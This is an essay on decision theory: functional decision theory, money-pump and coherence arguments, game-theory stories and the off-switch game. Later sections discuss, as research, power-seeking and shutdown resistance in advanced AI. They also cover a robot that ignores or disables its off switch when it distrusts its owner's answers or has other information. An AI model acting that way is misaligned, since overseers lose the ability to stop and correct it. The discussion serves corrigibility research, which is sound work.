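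The losses in this case can't be compared to a gambler's bad luck, because they don't depend on a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. If every generation of the family follows the theory, every generation suffers for it. A defender can still say that the policy gives each of them what he wants most, his own existence, but he already exists by the time he decides.

Some criticisms concern the definition of the theory instead of its advice. The formula requires the probability of each state if a function had a different output, but that is impossible, just as 34 + 42 can't be 77. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has a full account of such suppositions, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign has the opposite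 meaning in that country, and different things if it has the same meaning. The calculator's physical workings don't determine what the sign means, so it may also be unclear whether a predictor is computing your function. Demski calls the problem of defining these suppositions grave, but thinks causal decision theory will eventually face a version of it too.

The vagueness limits how much Bomb can prove, because the critic must first derive the theory's recommendation. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) objects both that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that its supposed recommendations are extremely implausible. A critic can hold these objections only as alternatives, since a theory with no recommendations can't give bad ones. MacAskill's description reduces the problem by stipulating that the predictor ran a simulation. *Critiques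 of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory by arguing that one-boxing follows in Newcomb's problem if we assume that the person and the predictor depend on the same function. Under the same assumption, the theory recommends Left in Bomb.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to make the advice easier to accept by treating taking Left as a way of cooperating with your past self, who would have wanted you to be a Left-taker. It presents this as a consideration from outside decision theory that leads to the same choices in practice. Loyalty to your past self is a more familiar motive, but it may not be strong enough. People usually weigh loyalty against other things, and few would burn to death to honour a commitment they never made, when its purpose was to save them $100.

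### When a defender rejects the case

Defenders of every theory in this dispute have at some point dismissed a case as unfair, sometimes rightly. If a tyrant burned all functional decision theorists at the stake, they would do badly, but that wouldn't be evidence against their reasoning. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that you can make any theory lose by rewarding people simply for using a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. MacAskill objects that they can't define the class of fair problems precisely.

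A rough test of whether a scenario is unfair is to keep a person's choices the same, change the theory behind them, and see whether the payoff changes. It changes in the tyrant case. It doesn't change in the adversarial offer, because an evidential theorist who was equally predictable and bought a box on a whim would also lose $0.25 on average. It also doesn't change in Bomb, if the choices held fixed include what the person would do in the simulation. So unfairness is not a good objection to using the adversarial offer against causal decision theory or Bomb against functional decision theory.

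A case may also leave out something that affects the answer. Filling the gap in each plausible way shows whether the objection survives. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulation showed an empty Left box, the simulated person would have taken it, so the real bomb must be a mistake. In that case, what you do on seeing a bomb had no effect on the prediction, so functional decision theory also recommends Right. If the simulation showed a bomb, the theory recommends Left and the objection stands. MacAskill needs the second version and can stipulate it.

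The remaining defence is that some cases are too strange for anyone's intuitions to be reliable. An error rate of one in a trillion trillion is a good example, because nobody could be sure that a predictor was that accurate. Suppose you would take Left, and you initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor was tossing a coin. Once you see the bomb, the odds become about 500,000 trillion to one in favour of the coin. The sense that Left is crazy may come partly from this suspicion, even though readers are supposed to ignore it.

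The suspicion also changes the theory's advice. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor tosses a coin, a policy of taking Left carries a one-in-two-million risk of death. Saving $100 justifies that risk only for someone who values their life at less than $200 million. A person who values their life at $10 million should switch to Right if the chance of a coin toss is more than about 1 in 50,000. Many functional theorists who met a real bomb and a real note could therefore pay the $100 without going against their theory.

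Intuitions about a case can also come from something other than the feature being tested. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that people who reject causal decision theory's advice in some of these cases may simply dislike risk. The paper mainly discusses a variant of the adversarial offer in which one can take a safe sum instead of either box, but it also applies the idea to the psychopath button. Causal theorists could then treat the intuition as they already treat Allais's gambles, either by making room for risk aversion or by explaining it away. This works better for the button, where one outcome is death, than for the original adversarial offer, where the buyer loses on average whatever his attitude to risk.

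One way to deal with a scenario's strangeness is to keep its structure and make everything else ordinary. For example, we could replace the bomb with a $200 charge, keep the price of Right at $100, and make the predictor right 99% of the time. Someone who would take Left even after seeing the charge pays $200 in 1% of rounds, or $2 per round on average. Someone who would take Right after seeing it pays $100 in 99% of rounds, or $99 on average. People could play this version for real money, and Left-takers would do better than Right-takers by an average of $97 per round. MacAskill could still object that each Left-taker who paid $200 could have paid $100 by taking Right.

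## Tracing a bad outcome to a premise: money pumps and coherence

The adversarial offer counts against causal decision theory because the buyer ends up poorer than he needed to be. Philosophers and economists use similar losses to defend expected utility theory, arguing that anyone who violates it can end up paying for nothing. Some writers on AI expect advanced AI systems to avoid such losses, and conclude that these systems will behave like maximisers of expected utility. This prediction combines a theorem with stories about trading, and the stories make one of its premises easy to miss.

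### Four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists its four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
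- Independence: the axiom that people break in Allais's gambles, on which mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's.

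*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death. Continuity requires this person to accept some risk of death, even if only a tiny one, to get the second bar.

The theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, without any reference to trade or loss. It gives no reason to have those preferences, so money pumps are used to argue for them.

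### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns A. It will pay a trader a cent to swap A for C, another cent to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then owns A again but has three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Gustafsson tells this as a story about a corrupt dean in 1955. A new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She would give up $500 for one step up in rank but not $1,000 for two, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, and after three changes the professor is back at A and $60 poorer.

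A professor who knew which offers were coming could escape the pump by stopping at C, because she would see that taking B leads to paying for A again, and she prefers C to A. But the dean can rearrange the offers. He first offers to let her keep A for $20 and end the matter there. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C. She knows she would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. Since refusing the first offer would leave her with B, she prefers to pay $20 and keep A, though she could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

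The professor knows every offer in advance and predicts her own choices correctly, so neither ignorance nor bad planning explains the loss. The obvious remaining explanation is that her preferences are cyclic.

### From professors to machines

Thornley traces the AI version of the argument to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro set out to derive expected utility theory from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky later defended the idea with short trading stories, such as one in which an agent pays a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. In Yudkowsky's account, a family of "coherence theorems" supports the conclusion that an agent which doesn't waste what it wants will look as if it has consistent probabilities and a utility function. Other writers added that such an agent would probably seek power and resist shutdown.

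If this argument worked, we could predict the form of an advanced AI's preferences without knowing how engineers will build it or what they will train it on.

Thornley reviewed the cited theorems and found that none supports the forecast. Several, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, establish only which preferences a utility function can represent. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It covers policies for acting on observations, where a policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, the undominated policies are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete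 and transitive.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that every theorem has conditions and that nobody lists them all when summarising one in English. Shah also proved a small coherence theorem. If an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no series of switches can money-pump it, then its preferences contain no cycle of three worlds. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding such cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. They came to agree about what the theorems establish, and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or merely left out a condition. The omitted condition matters because a capable agent might not satisfy it.

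### The egg and the album

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and completeness allows only one of them, indifference. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills is indifferent, and an eleventh bill in one pot would make them prefer it. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither after someone added a dollar to the egg. This is a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out, even though an agent with such a gap can still choose when it has to.

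Doubts about the axiom date back to the start of modern decision theory. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who argued against treating it as a requirement of rationality. Mandler (2025) explains in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* that preferences can have gaps when a person thinks several utility functions are reasonable guides to a decision and those functions conflict.

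Gaps in preferences also allow a money pump. A collector owns the egg, and a dealer offers to swap it for the album. The collector has no preference between them and agrees. The dealer then offers the egg back for the album and $1. The collector also has no preference between the album and the egg minus $1, and agrees again. The collector ends up with the same egg and $1 less, despite knowing both offers in advance.

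This resembles the professor's story, except that her preferences required her to pay. The collector could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. Under a rule Thornley proposes, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. A collector who follows this rule avoids the loss by keeping the album after giving up the egg, because the egg minus $1 is worse than the egg.

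Here, "option" has to mean the final result of all the trades. Otherwise, someone who once turned down a good cake for a better one could never again accept a biscuit.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to take something it likes less, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. If B and C were both worse than A, it would take A, so if it moves on, at least one of them is not worse. Now suppose the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. This leaves C, which would be a bad result only if the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have taken A instead of moving on.

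The collector is therefore a counterexample to applying the coherence theorems to AI, not to the theorems themselves. An agent can violate the theorems' assumption of complete preferences and still avoid every dominated outcome.

### Is the egg a sunk cost?

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. He argues that only the options still available should matter. Once the collector has given up the egg, those are the album and the egg minus $1, and the collector has no preference between them. So the second swap cannot be the mistake. The mistake must be the first swap, because after it the collector might end up worse off and can't end up better off.

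A rational collector, on this view, avoids such positions. That would prevent the original loss, but Gustafsson shows how a dealer can exploit the caution. The dealer makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as the collector accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

A collector who refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. A cautious collector reasons backward from the fourth offer, a choice between the egg and the album minus $1. The collector prefers neither and might take either. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything better than the album, so the cautious collector would accept it. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the collector might choose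 either. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to the egg minus $2 and couldn't lead to anything preferable to the egg minus $1. So the cautious collector accepts the first offer and pays the dollar, and this time has no acceptable alternative.

A collector who follows Thornley's rule does better, because the dealer never gets any money. After refusing the first offer, the collector won't accept the second, because the egg minus $2 is worse than the egg minus $1. At the third offer, the rule allows either answer. If the collector refuses the album, the rule then forbids the album minus $1, so the egg stays where it is.

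The pump therefore depends on the principle that what you turned down shouldn't influence what you choose now. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this principle. Gustafsson acknowledges that the argument for completeness fails if rationality requires you to stick to a plan whenever you don't prefer to abandon it. But he doubts that rationality requires this, because it is hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning a plan you don't prefer to follow.

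He may be right about rationality, but the forecast about AI needs a different claim. Thornley points out that philosophers use money pumps to establish what rational agents must do, whereas AI writers use them to predict what advanced agents will do. A machine that remembers what it refused can keep its dollar whether or not any principle requires it to. The cautious collector pays for protection against a choice that the collector fully controls. If competition or training eliminates agents that lose money, it should eliminate that collector before the one who follows the rule.

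Another objection is that the rule merely gives the collector a new preference, for the album over the egg minus $1. To test this, we can offer the collector the same two options when they haven't already turned down the egg. The collector could still choose either one. If they really preferred the album, they would choose it whether or not they had turned down the egg.

Losing completeness also weakens the case for the other axioms. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Even with that assumption, Gustafsson finds only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity, in which the exploiter receives a fixed payment in return for an arbitrarily small chance of having to give something up.

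Incomplete preferences raise a further difficulty for independence. Suppose someone would like an extra apple and an extra orange, but can't compare apples with oranges. They are offered a coin toss in which they either gain three apples and lose an orange, or gain three oranges and lose an apple. On average they gain one of each, which seems a reason to accept, but they don't prefer either result to doing nothing. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers the principle that one should prefer one option to another only if one prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. For agents with many such gaps in their preferences, this principle conflicts with independence, and the paper explores giving up independence.

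### A market without a utility function

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that financial markets also have preferential gaps, even though markets are the standard example of something that is hard to exploit. A market accepts a change only if none of the traders involved vetoes it, so it behaves like a committee whose decisions must be unanimous.

Ann and Ben are the only two traders in a market, and each wants as much money as possible. If Ann has $70 and Ben has $30, they won't agree to switch to $30 for Ann and $70 for Ben. If they start from the second division, they won't agree to switch to the first. Ben would still veto that switch if it gave Ann $71 instead of $70, because his own share would still fall from $70 to $30. But if they start with $70 for Ann and $30 for Ben, both accept a change that gives Ann $71 and leaves Ben's share the same.

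No single utility function fits this pattern. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, the division that gives Ben $70 would have the same utility as one that gives Ben $30 and Ann $70, and as one that gives Ben $30 and Ann $71. Those two would then have equal utility, but the market prefers the one with the extra dollar.

A dealer can't pump this market either. Every accepted trade leaves both traders at least as well off, so no series of trades can return them to where they started with less money. But the market's behavior depends on its history, because Ann and Ben will stay near whichever division they begin with. An outsider who saw only the $100 total would not know how the market would respond to the next offer.

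### The pizza contract

Wentworth later decided that this argument had missed something. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee of this kind can do better by signing a contract, and that the contract tends to complete its preferences. Their example is a shared pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
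| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose that on 40 evenings David and John have mushroom pizza and can swap it only for anchovy, and that on another 120 they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, and David's utilities add up to 400 and John's to 200. If both gave up all their vetoes, John would gain a great deal, but David's total would fall to 360 because he would lose anchovy on 120 evenings. Instead, John never vetoes anchovy, and David gives up his veto on a third of the anchovy evenings, chosen by lot. They still eat anchovy 120 times, but in effect they have replaced the 40 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni.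 David's total rises to 440 and John's to 240.

With this contract, the committee acts like a single person who counts David's utility twice and John's once, and who therefore values mushroom at 4 and anchovy and pepperoni at 7 each. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences like these are unstable because whoever has them can gain by making them more complete.

The argument is weaker when the offers come one after another. Suppose a single agent with these preferences has mushroom and knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. It has no preference against either swap, so it can make both and end up with pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, without a contract. A committee would need a contract because David would want to stop at anchovy. Thornley's original rule doesn't cover this case, since it only forbids results that are worse than something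 the agent already refused. The agent also has to look ahead and not settle for an option when it can reach a better one, and Thornley has since proposed a rule that also requires this.

Foresight within a single evening doesn't help in the example with 160 evenings, because each evening brings only one offer. The agent does gain by planning for all the evenings together, and its best plans then look like those of a utility maximiser. This is true in general if the agent can randomise between plans, because any plan that cannot be improved for every member of the committee at once then maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. But the weights can differ from one set of choices to the next. The committee might count David twice for this year's pizzas and John twice for next year's holidays, and its original preferences don't determine which weights it uses.

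Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weak points. The argument assumes that David and John ignore the future while they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, that they agree about which offers are likely, and that their bargaining doesn't break down. A designer who chooses an agent's preferences in advance could do what the contract does, and the training process might too.

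The dispute matters for safety because Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to make AI systems accept shutdown. A delivery robot, for example, might have a preferential gap between being switched off at noon and at six. If the gap is wide enough, the robot won't give up even a small amount of resources to delay shutdown. If it completes its preferences and comes to prefer the later time, it will give up resources for the delay, up to the amount it values those six hours. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences can't provide this kind of safety unless someone finds a way around their argument.

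### Anything can maximise something

Shah had raised a different problem in 2018, one that would remain even if every agent had complete preferences. Any policy maximises expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to a complete history of what the agent observes and does if every action in it is the one the policy would take, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible value.

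One of Shah's examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories of constant twitching. The professor who pays three bribes to get her own contract back also maximises a utility function, one that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of bribes. Any behaviour can be described this way, so the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility rules out nothing and cannot be used to predict that an AI will seek power, resist shutdown or do anything else in particular.

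This is consistent with Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps can't be an expected-utility maximiser, because the two claims concern utilities over different things. The collector's preferences are over the egg, the album and the money, and no utility function over those things represents the preferences. A utility function over whole histories can still fit everything the collector does, because it can treat "the egg minus $1 after turning down the egg" as a different outcome from "the egg minus $1". So the forecast either allows utilities over whole histories, which makes it too broad to predict anything, or it concerns a narrower set of outcomes and needs an argument that the agent's preferences over them will be complete.

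Money-pump arguments also need some limit on how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes, since otherwise the professor could say that she enjoys the bribery. Gustafsson would distinguish two outcomes only when it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. This limit relies on a view about what is worth wanting, and an AI might want something else. The same issue arose with the log of key presses, where the agent's tendency to avoid shutdown depended on whether its rewards could vary with the log.

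### What the trading stories support

The professor's story still supports a limited prediction. An agent that cares about money and contracts, and regularly meets people like the dean, will keep losing money as long as its preferences over those contracts are circular. If those losses matter in its training, we would expect training to remove the circularity. The complete class theorem shows that an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive will choose a dominated policy if it departs from expected utility maximization.

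Whether advanced AI will have goals of the right kind is a separate question. Thorstad notes that many arguments for power-seeking assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals, often meaning roughly that they maximise expected utility, and cites the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) for doubts about this assumption. Shah thinks that the case for AI risk needs an argument that AI will be goal-directed, and that there are plausible arguments for this that don't rely on coherence. Thornley agreed. Such arguments have to draw on facts about how developers build and train their systems, but the original forecast was supposed to work without those facts.

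Failing to maximise expected utility would not make an AI safe, either. Ann and Ben can't agree on how to divide their money, but both approve of any change that brings in more without taking from either of them, even at someone else's expense. An AI with many gaps could seek resources in the same way if every utility function it took seriously favoured having them. The delivery robot accepts shutdown only because its gap lies between the two switch-off times, and its designers would have to find a way to create and maintain that gap.

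## How the story attached to a game changes its answer

Whether the dealer could take the collector's dollar depended on whether the collector would act on what they had already turned down, and the list of offers left that out. Similarly, a table of a game's choices and payoffs can look complete and still leave open what sensible players would do. Readers then fill the gap from the story that comes with the table.

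Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, divide game theory into a structure, a narrative and a body of theory. The structure is a table or tree of the players' choices and payoffs. The narrative is the story that connects these choices and payoffs to a real or invented situation. The theory consists of rules for building structures and a menu of solution concepts, which are methods for working out how the players will or should play. One method is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Different methods can give different answers for the same structure, and Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer argue that the reason for preferring one has to come from the story.

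### Chicken

Here are one player's payoffs in a game with two choices. The other player's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Other player picks X | Other player picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pick X | 2 | 1 |
| Pick Y | 3 | 0 |

The table could describe almost anything. In the story that usually goes with it, two people drive straight at each other, and the first to swerve loses face as the "chicken". The players are the drivers, X is swerving, and Y is driving on. The story also explains the order of the numbers, since winning is better than humiliation and humiliation is better than death. Because the drivers are testing their courage, we can ignore motives that would make this a different game, such as wanting to wreck the car for the insurance money.

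This structure has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each driver tosses a coin to decide, and they crash a quarter of the time. The story doesn't distinguish the drivers, so we have no reason to expect one of them in particular to swerve.

Suppose Maud and Pilar both want the corner pitch at a street market. If both offer to share, each gets half. If only one insists, she gets the whole pitch and the other sets up beside the bins. If both insist, the manager sends them home. The payoffs can be exactly those of Chicken, with insisting in place of driving on. But Maud has had the corner for eleven years, and both of them know it, so most people would expect Pilar to give way. The two games are isomorphic if the list of relations covers only choices and payoffs, but the prediction about Pilar depends on Maud's eleven years at the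 corner, which aren't on that list.

Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer use an example from a textbook by Ken Binmore. Two saboteurs parachute into enemy territory, lose each other, and have to meet again. Any place will do if both choose it, so every place on the map is an equilibrium. The map shows a bridge, and because the saboteurs have the same training and the same map, they may well both go there.

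### From a story to a structure

Modellers also work in the other direction, building a game from a story. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a party of hunters who could catch a deer only if everyone stayed at his post, and thought that any hunter who saw a hare within reach would run after it. A well-known textbook turns this into a game between two hunters who choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A stag is worth 4 and a hare 1. If both hunt the stag, they share it equally and get 2 each. This is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching to a hare. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing.

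The textbook describes these changes as filling in a few details. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer object that cutting the party to two hunters is a deliberate distortion, and this distortion can change the answer. If five hunters split the same stag, each share would be worth only 0.8. If everyone could catch a hare instead, each hunter would do better to leave his post whatever the others did, and Rousseau's pessimism would be correct.

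Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer report that the historian of economics Mary Morgan had at first found the stories told about the Prisoner's Dilemma unsatisfying, because everyone knew the ending in advance. Morgan later concluded that the text around the payoff table contains much of what produces that ending, including the players' rationality and the rule that they can't collaborate. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer reply that the assumptions about rationality belong to the solution concepts, and that the story only gives grounds for choosing one of them.

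Morgan also argues that a story matches a type of situation to a particular real one, and that readers can then judge whether the match is plausible. Quack and Herfeld summarise this argument in *The Role of Narratives in Transferring Rational Choice Models into Political Science*, and describe how the political scientist William Riker used narratives this way in 1962, when he applied game theory to political coalitions.

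### The chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten devised the best-known case in which a story and a proof conflict. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974; journal publication 1978) uses the story to aid explanation, not to model a real market. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local person could open a rival shop. The potential rivals decide one after another, and each can see everything that has happened so far. When a rival opens, the store can either share the market or start a price war.

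| | Rival's payoff | Store's payoff in that town |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Rival opens, store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Rival opens, price war | 0 | 0 |

The store wants the largest total over all 20 towns. In the twentieth town, the store has no later rivals to frighten, so a price war would only replace a payoff of 2 with 0, and the store will share. The twentieth rival can work this out and will open, because opening earns it 2 and staying out earns it 1. A price war in the nineteenth town would not change that outcome, so the store shares there too, and the nineteenth rival opens. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals open, the store never fights, and it earns 40.

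Hardly anyone would run the store like this. It seems much better to fight the first few rivals and frighten off the rest. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, gives an example in which the store fights the first seven rivals and earns nothing from them. If the next nine stay out, the store has made 45 with four towns to go. Selten accepted the proof but wrote that he would fight, and would be very surprised if fighting failed to deter rivals. He had met nobody who said they would follow the induction. He thought that explaining how people behave would require a theory of limited rationality.

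In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) questioned whether players can be certain of what others will do. Suppose you can take a sum of money or leave the decision to a stranger. The stranger can give you $1,000,000 and herself $1, or leave you both with nothing. You know she is sensible, and neither of you will learn who the other is. If you are certain she will take the dollar, you should turn down $999,999. When Rosenthal asked people about this choice, they always named some amount below $1,000,000 that they would take rather than leave the decision to her.

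In the chain-store game, the twentieth rival may likewise think there is some chance of a price war. That makes opening less attractive, so the store has a little to gain from fighting in the nineteenth town, and a price war there becomes more likely. If people are more likely to make a losing choice when they lose less by it, then the earlier a rival's turn comes, the more likely it thinks a price war is, and many of the early rivals stay out.

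### A small doubt about the store

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, got this result while keeping every player fully rational. In Kreps and Wilson's model, from *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the store knows its own payoffs but its rivals aren't quite sure of them. There is a small probability that the store is tough, meaning that it gains from price wars, perhaps because its owner enjoys them. Otherwise it is an ordinary store with the payoffs in Selten's table.

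A tough store always fights, so an ordinary store that shares a market even once reveals that it isn't tough, and every later rival will open. If an ordinary store fights, the rivals can't tell which kind it is.

Suppose the rivals start with a probability of 1/10 that the store is tough. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first 17 rivals stay out, because even an ordinary store would fight them to protect its reputation. The eighteenth rival opens, because an ordinary store would now fight with probability 1/3, which makes the total chance of a price war 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.4, low enough to take the risk. If a price war follows, the remaining rivals raise their probability that the store is tough from 1/10 to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. An ordinary store earns 85 from the first 17 towns and an expected total of 6 from the last three. Together that is 91, more than twice what it earned under Selten's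 assumptions.

Much smaller doubts also deter rivals. A rival opens only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most one half. A tough store would certainly fight, so each time a rival opens and meets a price war, the probability that the store is tough at least doubles. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, this can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take it above 1. So at most nine rivals would open against a store that always fought, however many towns there were. With 20 towns and the same starting probability, the first 11 rivals stay out.

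Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the rivals might stay out even if they all knew the store was ordinary, as long as each suspected that some of the others didn't know. The store might then fight to keep its reputation among those others, so opening would be risky for any of them. Selten's proof requires the store's payoffs to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

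The theorem is therefore true, but it doesn't apply to the store that fights. Readers who imagined a real chain store did not assume common knowledge, and most of them probably didn't notice that the proof needed it.

Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer treat the chain store as a case where the story justifies giving up backward induction for another way of solving the game. Kreps and Wilson instead keep its central principle, that each player must choose well from every point in the game onwards, and change the game's structure. On this view, the story contained a fact about the situation that Selten's tree had left out. This seems the better explanation because it also predicts that the intuition should fail if everyone could be certain about the store, since fighting would then be pointless.

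The modeller still has to decide which doubt to add. If the rivals suspect that the store may be unusually gentle and never fight, the result doesn't change, because an ordinary store would share in the last town anyway and the induction proceeds as before. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a cleverly chosen doubt could produce almost any result in a long game, and wrote that game theory would not help anyone choose it. Their model shows that deterrence can be rational, but concluding that this is why a particular firm's rivals stay out would require evidence about what those rivals believe.

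Another objection, from Trockel, was that adding doubt about payoffs changes Selten's story, in which the players have complete information. Trockel instead redrew the game so that the store secretly decides how it will respond before each rival moves. Deterrence is then an equilibrium without any doubt about payoffs. But it requires the last rival to stay out for fear of a response that could only leave the store worse off, and backward induction was meant to rule out that kind of threat.

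### The off-switch game

The off-switch game raises the same question about a machine, namely what it must know, or not know, before it will let someone switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to either allow it or switch the robot off.

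Suppose a gardening robot doesn't know whether its owner wants an old hedge removed. Removing it is worth +60 to her if she does and −40 if she doesn't, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. She knows which is true.

| | She wants it removed | She wants it kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless owner | 60 | 0 | 30 |

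Waiting is best because the owner stops the robot only when removing the hedge would be bad for her, and in that case the robot is also better off not removing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the owner always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the owner's private knowledge with a device from the economist John Harsanyi. Nature moves first by drawing the action's value at random, and only the owner sees the result. Kreps and Wilson used the same device in the chain-store game, where Nature decides at random whether the store is tough and only the store sees the result. The store's private knowledge makes its rivals stay out, and the owner's makes the robot wait.

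### An owner who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e. If she wants the hedge removed, the robot gets 60 with probability 1 − e. If she wants it kept, the robot gets −40 with probability e. Waiting is therefore worth

½ · 60(1 − e) − ½ · 40e = 30 − 50e,

which is more than the 10 for acting at once only if e is below 0.4. With a more confused owner, a robot that cares only about her interests will ignore the switch.

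At e = 0.5, her answers are unrelated to what she wants, and waiting is worth 5. Waiting would be worth the same if lightning tripped the switch half the time. In both stories, the robot waits and then the switch either trips or doesn't. But the theorem applies only to a switch whose use depends on the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a less extreme example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a responsible car would not offer the toddler an off switch.

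Whether the robot should wait also depends on how confident it is. Suppose the owner is wrong 10% of the time, and the robot has read enough of her messages to estimate a probability q that she wants the hedge removed. Acting at once is then worth 60q − 40(1 − q), and waiting is worth 54q − 4(1 − q). Waiting is better only if q is less than 6/7, or about 86%. A robot that keeps learning about its owner may therefore stop deferring to her long before she is willing to give up a working switch.

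Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the owner's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful. In the hedge example, an owner who made mistakes would overrule the robot in some cases where it was right.

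### A sign error

These robots at least have correct beliefs about how likely the action is to be good. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person in charge knows the risky action's actual value. In one robot out of ten, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates the −50 as +54.

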